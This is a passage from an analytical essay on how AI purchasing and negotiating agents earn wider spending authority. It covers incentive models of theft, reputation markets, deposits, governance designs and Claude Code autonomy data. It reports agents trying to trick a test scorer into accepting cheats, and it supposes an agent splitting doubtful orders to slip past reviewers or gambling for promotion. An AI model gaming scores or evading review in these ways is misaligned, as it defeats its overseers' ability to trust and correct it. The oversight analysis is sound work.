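rL + δrL + δ²rL + … = rL/(1 − δ).

Stealing is worth L, so the agent stays honest only if r is at least 1 − δ. With a fee of 4 per cent and δ = 0.95, honesty is worth 0.8L, so the agent steals in the first month. Because L cancels out of the condition, cutting a constant limit from $10,000 to $1,000 reduces the firm's loss but doesn't make the agent less willing to steal.

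Now let the limit grow by a share g each month. An agent that works honestly this month and steals next month gets

rL + δ(1 + g)L.

At 3 per cent growth this comes to about 1.02L, which is more than the agent would get by stealing now. The agent faces the same comparison each month, so it keeps waiting as long as growth stays above (1 − r)/δ − 1, about 1.05 per cent here. Once growth stops, waiting another month is worth only 0.99L, so the agent steals.

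If the limit starts at $1,000 and stops rising at $10,000, the agent behaves perfectly for six and a half years and then takes $10,000 in the month the limit reaches that maximum.

### Schemes with a top level

If a scheme has a top level, the natural time for such an agent to steal is when it reaches that level. This is true whether the limit rises steadily or in large, infrequent promotions. If the firm tells an agent with a $1,000 limit that it will eventually get a final limit of $10,000, the agent will wait up to about six years for the promotion and steal in its first month at the new level. Keeping the top level secret doesn't help much, because the agent can wait until it sees that its limit has stopped rising.

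The theft can also come earlier, while the limit is still going up. Suppose the firm adds $30 a month to a limit that began at $1,000. The limit grows by 3 per cent in the first month, but the percentage shrinks as the limit rises, dropping below 1.05 per cent once the limit passes $2,850. A limit based on the Beta tally also grows this way as long as the record stays clean.

The firm could give agents a reason to stay honest at the highest limit by raising their fee there from 4 to 5 per cent. On a $10,000 limit this costs $100 a month per agent, or $2,000 in present value. But the firm would have to pay it to every agent who reached that limit. If only one in twenty would otherwise steal the $10,000, the expected loss from theft is $500 per agent, so the higher fee costs four times what it saves.

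A long clean record does little to identify the agents who are waiting to steal. Suppose that of 100 new agents on the 3 per cent schedule, 90 would never steal, five are patient thieves with δ = 0.95, and five are impatient thieves with δ = 0.9. For the impatient thieves, waiting a month is worth 0.967L, so they steal immediately and the firm drops them. The patient thieves are now 5 of the remaining 95, or 5.3 per cent. Six years later they are still 5.3 per cent, because they have behaved exactly as the honest agents have.

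The record is still good evidence of competence, and it has screened out agents too impatient to wait for a high limit. But when the limit is at its highest, the chance of losing the next order is at least 5.3 per cent. With a tolerated loss of $5, the limit rule gives a limit of about $95, however many clean purchases came before.

### A reputation worth keeping and worth spending

The firm in this example sets the limit by a fixed schedule. In an open market, many clients each use an agent's reputation to decide how much business to give it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models such a market, in which an agent can cheat, abandon its identity and come back under a new one.

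One model splits reputation into two quantities, each between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how well clients have rated the agent, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports that rating. In the numerical work, the volume of business is proportional to √(FM), so an agent with a perfect rating and a maturity of 0.04 attracts only a fifth of the maximum volume.

Each period the agent either serves its clients or cheats them. If it serves them, it earns a fee on the volume it handles and chooses how much to spend on effort, which later improves its rating. If it cheats, it keeps a fraction θ of the volume, pays a restart cost and begins again with almost no reputation.

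The formulas are simplest when each transaction barely changes the agent's reputation. The table converts the baseline numbers to dollars by assuming a maximum volume of $10,000 a period. The fee is 6 per cent, a cheat keeps 70 per cent, restarting costs $500 and a new identity handles $100 a period.

| Volume per period | Honesty, δ = 0.9 | Cheating, δ = 0.9 | Honesty, δ = 0.925 | Cheating, δ = 0.925 |
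| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 | $1,600 | $974 |
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 | $3,200 | $2,374 |
| $6,000 | $3,600 | $3,754 | $4,800 | $3,774 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $8,000 | $6,574 |

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, the agent stays honest while its volume is small and cheats once its volume passes about $4,460. Each extra dollar of volume adds 70 cents to the value of cheating and 60 cents to the value of honesty. When δ is 0.925, the agent never cheats. Each extra dollar still adds 70 cents to the value of cheating but now adds 80 cents to the value of honesty, so the incentive to stay honest grows with volume.

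A better reputation therefore gives the agent more future fees to lose and more money within reach. Without deposits, temptation rises with reputation when θ(1 − δ) is greater than the fee and falls when it is smaller. A higher fee or a more patient agent strengthens the incentive to stay honest, and a larger θ weakens it. The restart cost doesn't affect whether temptation rises or falls with reputation, but it makes cheating less attractive at every level. In the table's first case, a restart cost of about $1,050 would keep the agent honest even at $10,000.

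Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model numerically and measure the share of combinations of level and maturity at which cheating is the better choice. This share shrinks as patience increases. The simple formula closely matches the full solution when reputation moves by a thousandth of the gap each period. With faster updating, the formula matches less well, and temptation may rise with reputation in some places and fall in others.

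They also compare an agent that must restart after cheating with one that can carry on under its old name. Cheating is generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when the agent must restart, because a mature agent that keeps its name also keeps most of its business when its average rating slips slightly. The Beta tally has the same weakness when a long record already contains a few failures. A firm should therefore end an agent's record after a theft rather than enter the theft as one more failed purchase.

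The model makes the agent's opportunity to misuse trust larger than it needs to be by assuming that clients respond mechanically to reputation and never consider what a highly rated agent will do next. A client who knew the numbers behind the table's first case would never let the agent handle more than about $4,460 at once. But nobody outside the operator's business is likely to know its discount factor precisely enough to calculate that limit.

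### What free names cost honest newcomers

A new name is far more useful to a thief if the firm gives every newcomer a limit worth stealing. Under the earlier schedule that starts at $1,000, an operator that could return under a new name every month at no cost would have no reason to wait six years. Stealing $1,000 a month forever is worth $20,000, while building up one identity and stealing once its limit reaches the maximum is worth about $1,700. Waiting would pay better only if a new name cost more than about $960, almost as much as a newcomer can steal.

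Honest newcomers must pay that price too. The fee at the starting limit is $40 a month, so $960 equals two years' earnings at that limit. An honest agent that expected only two years of work on the rising schedule would earn about $760 in present value, which is less than the price, so it would stay away.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask how much of this burden a market could avoid. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. A share α of the players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them. Anyone can change names for free, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

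If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous period, and nobody would cheat on purpose. When players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers have to fare worse than veterans. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues, a newcomer cooperates with a veteran, and the veteran sometimes cheats the newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the veteran cheats in about 58 per cent of these meetings.

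The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α) per period, or about 0.95 at α = 0.1, compared with 1 under permanent names. Each player loses about half a unit over a whole stay, all of it because players can't distinguish honest newcomers from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where mistakes happen. Trusting newcomers until somebody misbehaves fails in a large enough population, because somebody misbehaves by accident almost every period.

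They also find that the form of the dues affects how much value is lost overall. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses, but when newcomers begin with low-stakes dealings, nobody receives the value they give up. A low starting limit wastes value this way because the firm loses the large orders an honest newcomer could have handled. Paying newcomers a reduced fee for a while would at least leave the money with the firm.

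### Agents registered on a blockchain

In some open markets for AI agents, a new name already costs very little. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way for agents that have never dealt with each other to establish trust, using Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company controls. Its security is meant to be "proportional to value at risk", with client ratings for low-stakes tasks and stronger checks for high-stakes ones.

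The standard's Identity Registry gives each agent a digital token that points to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores the ratings attached to that token, and a separate Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. The owner can sell the token and the ratings go with it, so an operator can buy a mature reputation to exploit instead of spending years earning one.

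In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents. Depending on the blockchain, between 3 and 15 per cent had a valid description that listed at least one service. The Validation Registry was not yet in use. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that the number of identities had passed 550,000 by October.

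The Reputation Registry stops an owner from rating its own agent, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid or used the agent. Xiong and colleagues estimate that a single rating can push a typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 0.27 to 5.5 cents depending on the blockchain. On Base, the cheapest of the three, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating.

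They also flag 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as probably coordinated, because the same source first funded their accounts. That test could catch unrelated people who used the same funding service, so the true share may be lower. The finding that the ratings lack evidence doesn't depend on this test.

In the market these findings describe, ratings cost a few cents to buy, so a client can't learn much from them. An operator also has little fear of losing a reputation that it can replace for the same price. The sums at stake were still small in May, so the study is better evidence of how easily someone could abuse the system than of how much money anyone had lost.

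### Verified owners

The most direct way to stop participants from starting again under a new name is to tie each name to a person or company that can't be replaced. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who is applying and issues at most one identifier per person for each market. The intermediary can certify the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, so participants can keep their real names private but still can't start again. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without requiring newcomers to accept worse treatment at first.

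For AI agents, the identifier has to be tied to the owner, because one owner can run thousands of agents. Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend capping each owner's influence on ratings, rather than each account's. Verification can still fail, since an owner may borrow or buy other people's identities.

Preventing restarts isn't enough to stop theft at the top level, since the agent in the first example stole even though it could never come back. Verification helps there only if it lets the firm recover money. If honesty is worth 0.8L, the firm would need to recover the full amount one time in five to bring the expected gain from stealing down to 0.8L. A court judgment against a solvent company might achieve that, but a verified name wouldn't be enough in a country where the firm can't sue.

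### Deposits

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals also makes theft less profitable, without involving a court. In the first example, a deposit of 20 per cent of the limit would be just enough to deter theft. An early draft of ERC-8004 published by Ethereum leaves such penalties to separate validation protocols.

The deposit has to be larger if providing it costs the agent something. If locking up a dollar costs 1 cent a month in lost interest, honesty pays less and the required deposit rises to 25 per cent. If it costs 5 cents a month, no deposit will work. An agent that stays honest forever never gets its dollar back, and at δ = 0.95 the total discounted cost of leaving it there is exactly one dollar, the same amount the agent would lose by stealing.

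Gatta and colleagues find the same threshold, where locking up a dollar costs 1 − δ. When it costs more than that, a bigger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents that handle large volumes. In the simple case where reputation barely moves, a bigger deposit never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. Paying interest on deposits lowers their cost and makes them more effective.

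Gatta and colleagues find that a larger required deposit can also reduce the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and never increases it. The deposit grows with the volume of business, so each extra dollar of business brings less profit, and the agent has less reason to attract business by doing good work. Effort also tends to fall as the agent's rating rises, because further improvement attracts less new business. It tends to rise as the agent matures, because clients respond more to a good rating when more evidence supports it.

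They recommend setting the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating. In the table's first case, if locking up a dollar costs 3 cents a period, a deposit of about 8 per cent keeps the agent honest at every volume. It reduces the profit on a dollar of business from 6 cents to 5.76 cents, so any loss of effort is probably small. A 30 per cent deposit would reduce the profit to 5.1 cents.

Someone also has to decide when the agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees because they need no central authority to judge misconduct. However, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can shut out honest participants who are poor. Deposits can do the same. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, suggests that agents could stake money on their claims about what they can do and lose it after a confirmed wrong answer. This rule also punishes honest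 mistakes. If an honest purchasing agent loses its deposit on one order in a hundred, the deposit needed to prevent theft rises from 20 to 25 per cent, even when locking up money costs nothing.

### Slower growth and smaller totals

Slowing the growth of the limit postpones the theft, up to a point. At 1.5 per cent a month, the agent in the first example needs almost 13 years to reach $10,000, twice as long as at 3 per cent, and it stays honest until then. At 1 per cent, growth is too slow to be worth waiting for, so the agent steals $1,000 at once.

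The firm is better off with the early theft, because it loses a tenth as much and finds out immediately what kind of agent it has. But a dishonest agent will steal early only if it believes the slow growth will last. If it expects a big promotion after the trial period, it will wait. Slow growth also holds back honest agents, who would need 19 years to reach $10,000 at 1 per cent a month.

A firm can instead limit the total it has at risk, whatever names its suppliers use. In the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, each participant extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can cover it. If honest participants have extended $20 of trust to a group of thieves, they can lose at most $20 to the group at any time, even if it invents thousands of new members who vouch for each other. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities,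 exposure stayed within this limit. The system can't detect a patient thief that has earned real trust, but it prevents the thief from multiplying that trust under new names.

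## How AI purchasing and negotiating agents are given more authority

In 2026, researchers published several designs for graduated autonomy, in which an AI agent moves through levels of permission as its track record grows. Nearly all are based on the learning motive, and most are untested. Companies that sell purchasing and payment agents describe a simpler arrangement, in which people set the limits in advance or approve each payment.

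### What earns the authority

In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent's authority depends on its overall reputation. A ledger would record whether the agent completed each task, what resources it used, whether it kept to deadlines and constraints, and how the client judged the result. Each client would set the reputation required for each task, so even an agent with an excellent reputation might not qualify for a high-stakes one. Low-trust agents would face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with strong reputations would work with minimal intervention.

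Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, attach trust to each skill instead. A sales agent might screen customers alone while only drafting its side of a contract negotiation. Each skill has one of four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Shadow | Draft actions that nobody carries out |
| Assist | Act once a person has approved the draft |
| Autonomous-sampled | Act alone, while a person checks a sample |
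| Full | Act alone, with audits afterwards |

The agent's level of authority also affects what a manager can learn about it. In shadow mode, she can compare the purchasing agent's drafts with her buyers' choices at no risk. But when they choose different suppliers, she never finds out whether the supplier the agent chose would have delivered, so an agent that buys better than the staff may seem to be making mistakes.

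At the sampled level, the reviewer sees real outcomes, but fewer of them. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5 per cent of orders, and nobody notices a failure unless the reviewer checks that order. If she checks one order in ten, the agent will place 2,000 orders on average before she finds the first failure. At ten orders per working day, that takes most of a year.

A third approach ties authority to current conditions as well as to the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) counts evidence only if it is still valid and applies to the agent's current situation. In the paper's example, a firm authorises a trading agent based on tests that assumed a certain level of market volatility, and a severe disruption then breaks that assumption. The tests were sound, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, so the system might lower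 the agent's position limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to making recommendations.

The agent in this example loses authority without making a mistake. A purchasing agent with 300 clean orders from a year of steady prices could likewise lose part of its limit when prices began to swing. The Beta tally would not lower that limit until the agent failed. Shajari's approach reacts sooner, but someone must work out beforehand which conditions the old record depended on.

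### Who raises the limit and what lowers it

In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, only a person can raise a skill's level. A simple rule-based program can lower it after a severe drop in performance, and no AI agent can change it. Some actions, such as legal commitments and refunds above a threshold, stay restricted however well the agent has done elsewhere. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how ordinary results should change a skill's level, so a manager who adopts the scheme still needs something like the limit rule or Taneja and Weber's count of clean approvals.

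Another suggestion is to judge a pilot project mainly by how quickly the agent reaches full autonomy, with checks on how often its performance drops and how often the firm has to reverse a change. This gives whoever decides when to expand the agent's authority a reason to do so early. The checks help only if failures show up quickly, and sampling makes them slower to appear.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes four stages. Agents first advise people, then share the work with them, then carry out limited tasks under review, and finally act more freely within policies the organisation can audit. Progress should depend on demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety. Each organisation sets its own approval thresholds.

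Tomašev and colleagues would automate more of the tightening. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly, or a monitoring system flagged suspicious behavior, "circuit breakers" would cancel its active permissions, including any it had passed on to other agents. A manager could do the same without intending to punish the agent, simply because the alarm raised the estimated risk. Suppose somebody hijacks the purchasing agent on one day in 1,000, and an alarm goes off on 90 per cent of those days and on 1 per cent of ordinary days. After an alarm, there is about an 8 per cent chance that a hijacker is in control. If a hijacker would steal the whole value of an order, the limit rule cuts the agent's limit from $2,000 to about $60. The agent's long clean record doesn't help, because it covers only the time before any hijacking.

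Tomašev and colleagues warn that frequent automatic changes might cause a task to pass back and forth between barely qualified agents. They suggest waiting periods and slower reputation updates, but slower updates would also leave a failing agent with a high limit for longer.

A lower spending limit is of little use if it doesn't apply to orders the agent has already started. Shajari cites a case described by the security organisation OWASP, in which a procurement agent gets permission for a purchase, the user's own spending limit then falls, and the purchase still goes through on the old permission. He proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority. If an order approved under state 41 is still queued when new evidence lowers the limit and creates state 42, the system rejects the order and the agent must seek approval again under the new limit. The agent's authority can also recover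 as evidence improves, but never above a ceiling set by the principal.

A firm can also adjust an AI's authority gradually instead of in levels. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process the organisation has already validated. If the AI recommends spending $1,000, the validated process recommends $600 and the AI's weight is one quarter, the firm spends $700. The weight changes as evidence about the AI accumulates, but the AI's own statement of confidence doesn't count as proof of reliability. This works for quantities such as order sizes or portfolio positions, but a choice between two suppliers usually can't be averaged.

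### What the tests cover

The proposals from Tomašev and colleagues, Larsen and Moghaddam, and Cheng and colleagues are designs only. Cheng and colleagues illustrate theirs with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they don't present it as a working deployment or an experiment.

Shajari built a prototype for trading and ran it through scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored changes that should have made no difference, and rejected orders approved under an earlier state. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules give an agent the right amount of authority or that a firm using them would lose less money.

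Dixon comes closer to testing that. Using synthetic data, he compares his adaptive policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. He also runs a replay of historical markets. All six policies have the same information and differ only in how they set the AI's authority. When the AI is persistently poor, a simpler policy that immediately shifts weight back to the validated process does best. The adaptive policy scores highest when the AI is fragile, improving or good.

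The score is the paper's own measure of "governance utility," so the ranking depends on how Dixon weighs the benefits of using the AI against the risks. The simpler policy's success with a poor AI is unsurprising because a firm gains nothing by continuing to try out an AI that never improves.

### Purchasing and payment systems

Pactum sells AI agents that negotiate with suppliers for large companies. According to Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026), the customer's team sets price thresholds, ranges for contract terms and other rules before any negotiation starts. The agent may agree to anything within those bounds and must pass anything else to a person. Past results help it negotiate, but the customer decides how much it may agree to. These bounds resemble the fixed cap in Holmström's model, except that there are several of them.

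Pactum aims its agents at the many suppliers a company's buyers never have time to negotiate with, and leaves strategic deals to people. Pactum's *Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation* mentions one customer with more than 11,000 completed autonomous negotiations covering over $131 million of spending, or about $12,000 each. These are the vendor's own claims. The total counts only negotiations the agent completed, so it is not a success rate.

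*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, describes a progression from AI that assists human negotiators to AI that works alone within set limits. Walmart, for example, uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Starting with these items limits the cost of mistakes, but leaves open whether the agent's record on them would justify using it for larger contracts.

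Consumer payment systems can give the agent even less discretion. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a wallet from which an AI agent can request money for a purchase. A person must approve the request before the agent gets a one-time card or payment token, which can be restricted by amount, currency and merchant. Stripe says users of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, must also approve the total for every purchase.

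If every purchase is reviewed, a good record doesn't give the agent any more freedom. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval. A user could then raise the limit after a run of good purchases, but it wouldn't rise automatically.

Other payment products can also enforce limits. The payments company Eco lists one-time cards, expiring tokens, programmable allowances, cryptographic mandates and live approval. A firm could tie any of the first four to an agent's track record by issuing a larger allowance after enough good purchases, but it would still have to choose the rule for doing so.

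### Learning, reward or neither

Most of the proposals treat a record as evidence. Shajari's relies on this most, since authority lapses as soon as the evidence stops supporting it. The manager in Li, Matouschek and Powell's model has to honour a promise of authority even after she would prefer to take it back, but Shajari's system includes no such obligation. Shajari also argues that AI agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives.

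Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation as a predictor of reliability, but they also expect it to encourage good behavior, because an agent with a damaged reputation would earn less in future. Clients needn't promise anything for this incentive to work, just as voters needn't in Ashworth and colleagues' model, but the agent or its operator has to care about future business.

| Scheme | What earns authority | What changes it | Who decides | Motive |
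| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomašev and colleagues | An agent's reputation | Task results; anomalies can cancel permissions | Clients and automatic rules | Learning and reward |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Each skill | A person's review; a severe drop in performance | A person raises, a program may lower | Learning |
| Cheng and colleagues | An agent's demonstrated reliability | Validation and monitoring | The organisation | Learning |
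| Shajari | Evidence that applies to current conditions | New evidence or new conditions | Automatic, below a ceiling set by the principal | Learning |
| Dixon | Evidence about the AI's recommendations | Updated beliefs and risk | An automatic policy under the organisation's control | Learning |
| Pactum | No record required | New instructions from the customer | The customer's team | Neither |
| Stripe | No record required | Approval of a particular purchase | The user | Neither |

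### How users loosen their control

The best usage data on how people give AI agents more freedom come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

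Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The data are consistent with users learning from the agent's record, but they also allow other explanations. Claude Code originally required approval for each action by default, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the report's release in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. The comparison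 is therefore partly between heavy users and everyone else.

An agent sometimes chooses to ask a person instead of using its discretion. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A purchasing agent that asked at the right moments could safely have a higher spending limit than its failure rate on unassisted orders would suggest. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

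In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans to run without asking for approval at each step (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automatic checker reviews the agent's actions instead. The agent gets this freedom even with a new user who has never seen it work, based on evidence that Anthropic gathered from other people. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, during a session, the user has to approve actions again.

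Anthropic argued in part that manual approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment in which it replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

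The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting real code or real money. Even so, the result casts doubt on any scheme that gives an agent more authority for collecting approvals. Suppose a purchasing agent proposes a bad order 2 per cent of the time. If reviewers catch every bad order, the agent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 149 approvals in a row. If they catch only 13.6 per cent of bad orders, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. With a checker that catches 89 per cent, the chance is about 7 per cent.

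The drop during a session also shows how an agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A reviewer who approves everything by the fiftieth request has left most of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, with the agent. Fatigue causes this shift regardless of the agent's record.

### Why coding is only indirect evidence

Programmers can test code, compare it with earlier versions and review it before release. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's output in finance, law or medicine may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Its February report found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (individual actions, such as running a program) made through its general-purpose service for developers. Finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

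Purchasing also gives people less chance to step in than coding does. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and a user watching the screen could stop the agent and undo much of its work. An order may bind the firm as soon as the agent places it, and the goods may turn out to be faulty weeks later, so interrupting the agent more often is a poor substitute for approving orders in advance.

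Negotiation differs again because a supplier gains from finding the agent's weaknesses. If suppliers haven't found a weakness yet, a long run of good deals may not help much in predicting the next one.

### How people revise their trust

In Claude Code, the tasks, the users and the agent all changed over time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment with 240 American adults that controlled the agent's record. Each participant worked with a simulated AI on ten questions in each of three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time when finding grammar errors, 60 per cent when planning trips and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that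 the AI would get the next one right.

Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with the Beta tally. At the start of each task, they asked participants how they would change their estimate after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. From this they worked out how many past observations each participant's initial belief was worth, and so how much each later answer should have changed it. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have.

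A manager who did the same with the purchasing agent would be slow to raise its limit. After 300 clean purchases, the estimated failure rate should fall from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which would allow a limit of $2,000. A manager who lowered her estimate by only half as much would put the rate at 0.625 per cent and set a limit of $800. She would also react less to the next failure, cutting the limit by a sixth instead of a half. The experiment used only ten answers per task and much higher error rates, so it doesn't show that managers would misjudge a long record by this much.

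Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose final estimate was 10 points higher in one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is strict, since a person might reasonably expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. In this experiment, though, the carry-over moved estimates in the wrong direction. The two remaining tasks had an average accuracy of 45 per cent for participants who began with the most accurate task and 75 per cent for those who began with the least accurate.

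A manager who has watched an agent write excellent emails may set its starting limit for contracts too high, even if the software keeps a separate record for each skill.

Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Those with more general trust in automation also started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. Two managers could therefore set quite different opening limits for the same agent before either had seen it make a purchase.

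## Whether the promise of more authority can motivate an AI agent

A manager can misjudge an agent's record and still run a sensible scheme based on learning, because the agent doesn't need to care about its limit. A scheme that uses authority as a reward depends on the agent caring. Written out for a purchasing or negotiating agent, the reward argument has five premises:

1. Whoever makes the decisions values future authority, or something that comes with it.
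2. The decision-maker can connect its choices now with consequences later.
3. Whoever makes the choices now is also the one who gains later.
4. The principal will keep the promise.
5. The principal can tell good decisions from lucky ones.

A human employee usually meets the first three conditions because the same person chooses, remembers and gets promoted. With an AI agent, these roles may be split among the model (the trained network that produces each choice), the deployed agent (the model plus its instructions, tools, memory and permissions) and the provider (the company that supplies and updates the model).

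### The provider

A provider paid by volume has the career motive that the theory assumes. Suppose it charges 1 per cent of what the agent spends, and a higher limit would increase that spending from $200,000 to $300,000 a month. The higher limit is worth $1,000 a month to the provider, or $9,000 in present value at δ = 0.9 if it starts next month and lasts. If better price checks would increase the chance of getting the higher limit from 50 to 70 per cent, the provider should be willing to spend up to $1,800 on them for this customer. The provider can also plan ahead and keep track of its customers' decisions, so it satisfies the first two premises about as well as a human agent does.

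The third premise holds only in part, because the provider doesn't place the orders. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and fixes faults, so the promise can improve an order only through engineering the provider does beforehand. That engineering usually serves many customers. A change that costs $100,000 isn't worth making for one firm's $1,800, but it is worth making if 500 customers run similar schemes and together offer $900,000. One firm's promise may therefore have no effect on its own, even if a common practice of rewarding good records would have a large effect.

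A volume fee also biases the provider toward higher prices. If the agent negotiates a $10,000 order down to $9,000, the firm saves $1,000 and the provider loses $10. That loss is small next to a $9,000 raise, but once the limit can't rise any further, there is no raise to offset it. A flat subscription removes this bias but also most of the career motive, since the provider then gains from a higher limit only if it helps to keep the customer. A company that supplies only the underlying model and charges by the amount of text it processes also has little to gain from a higher limit, because a $20,000 order may take no more text than a $200 one.

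### The model

The provider's motive affects individual orders only indirectly, so a stronger version of the reward argument works only if the model itself responds to the promise of more authority. Shajari doubts that career or reputational incentives work on agents, but says only that agents don't inherently respond to them "in the manner of human decision makers", which doesn't rule out some other kind of response. He cites no evidence for this claim, which he makes while explaining that firms can safely give employees wide discretion because supervision, professional duty and the fear of losing a job restrain them.

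Models attend to how people score them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

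Pursuing a score is different from wanting authority, though. Developers train models on scores for the task at hand, but the prospect of a higher spending limit next quarter may have played no part in training. If the agent's instructions include the promotion rule, the model may treat it as another score to pursue. The promise would then change the agent's behavior, but perhaps in an unwelcome way, such as by leading it to split a doubtful order into small ones that a reviewer will readily approve.

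A firm could test whether the promise of more authority motivates an agent by running it through the same hundred past orders under different instructions. One version would promise a higher limit for good results, one would promise something worthless like a new dashboard label, and one would only ask for care. If only the promise of a higher limit changed the agent's choices, that would be decent evidence that the prospect of more authority motivates it. If all three versions had the same effect, the promise would be working as a request for care, and the firm could just ask.

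The theory takes the agent's preferences as given, but a firm can often change an AI agent's preferences. If the purchasing agent over-orders by $100, the firm can tell it to order $100 less, or ask the provider to fix the problem. If the agent keeps over-ordering despite a plain instruction, it would be odd to expect a conditional promise in the same instructions to work better.

### The deployed agent

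The spending limit and any memory carried between tasks belong to the deployed agent. An agent with no memory of earlier orders doesn't know whether it has made 3 clean purchases or 300, and won't find out whether its limit went up. The model may be able to reason about later consequences once someone describes them, but nothing in the agent's own experience connects them to its choices. One advantage is that the agent also doesn't know when it is one order short of promotion, so it can't take a risk at that point to get promoted.

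A log of past orders and a goal that extends beyond the current task can give the deployed agent something close to a career motive. If it is told to save the firm as much as possible over the year, and it saves 5 per cent on whatever it buys, then authority to spend another $60,000 a month is worth $3,000 a month by that standard. But those instructions already direct it towards the firm's savings, so promising it more authority corrects little and again gives it a reason to gamble.

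Premise 3 can also fail within a single deployed agent, because it may run many sessions at once under a shared limit. Suppose a bad order gains 5 for the session that places it, but loses the agent's 50 sessions 1 each in later freedom. A session that counts only its own gains and losses will place the order. But if the sessions run the same model on the same instructions, they will probably all choose alike, and if they all place bad orders, each gains 5 and loses 50. A session therefore has reason to hold back only if it reasons as though it were choosing for all the copies, or cares about what the others lose.

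### Keeping the promise

Premise 4 is weakest when the firm makes its promise to the agent itself. In Li, Matouschek and Powell's model, the manager keeps her promise because the agent would otherwise stop putting in effort. If an AI purchasing agent works equally hard whatever its spending limit, the manager doesn't have that reason to keep her promise.

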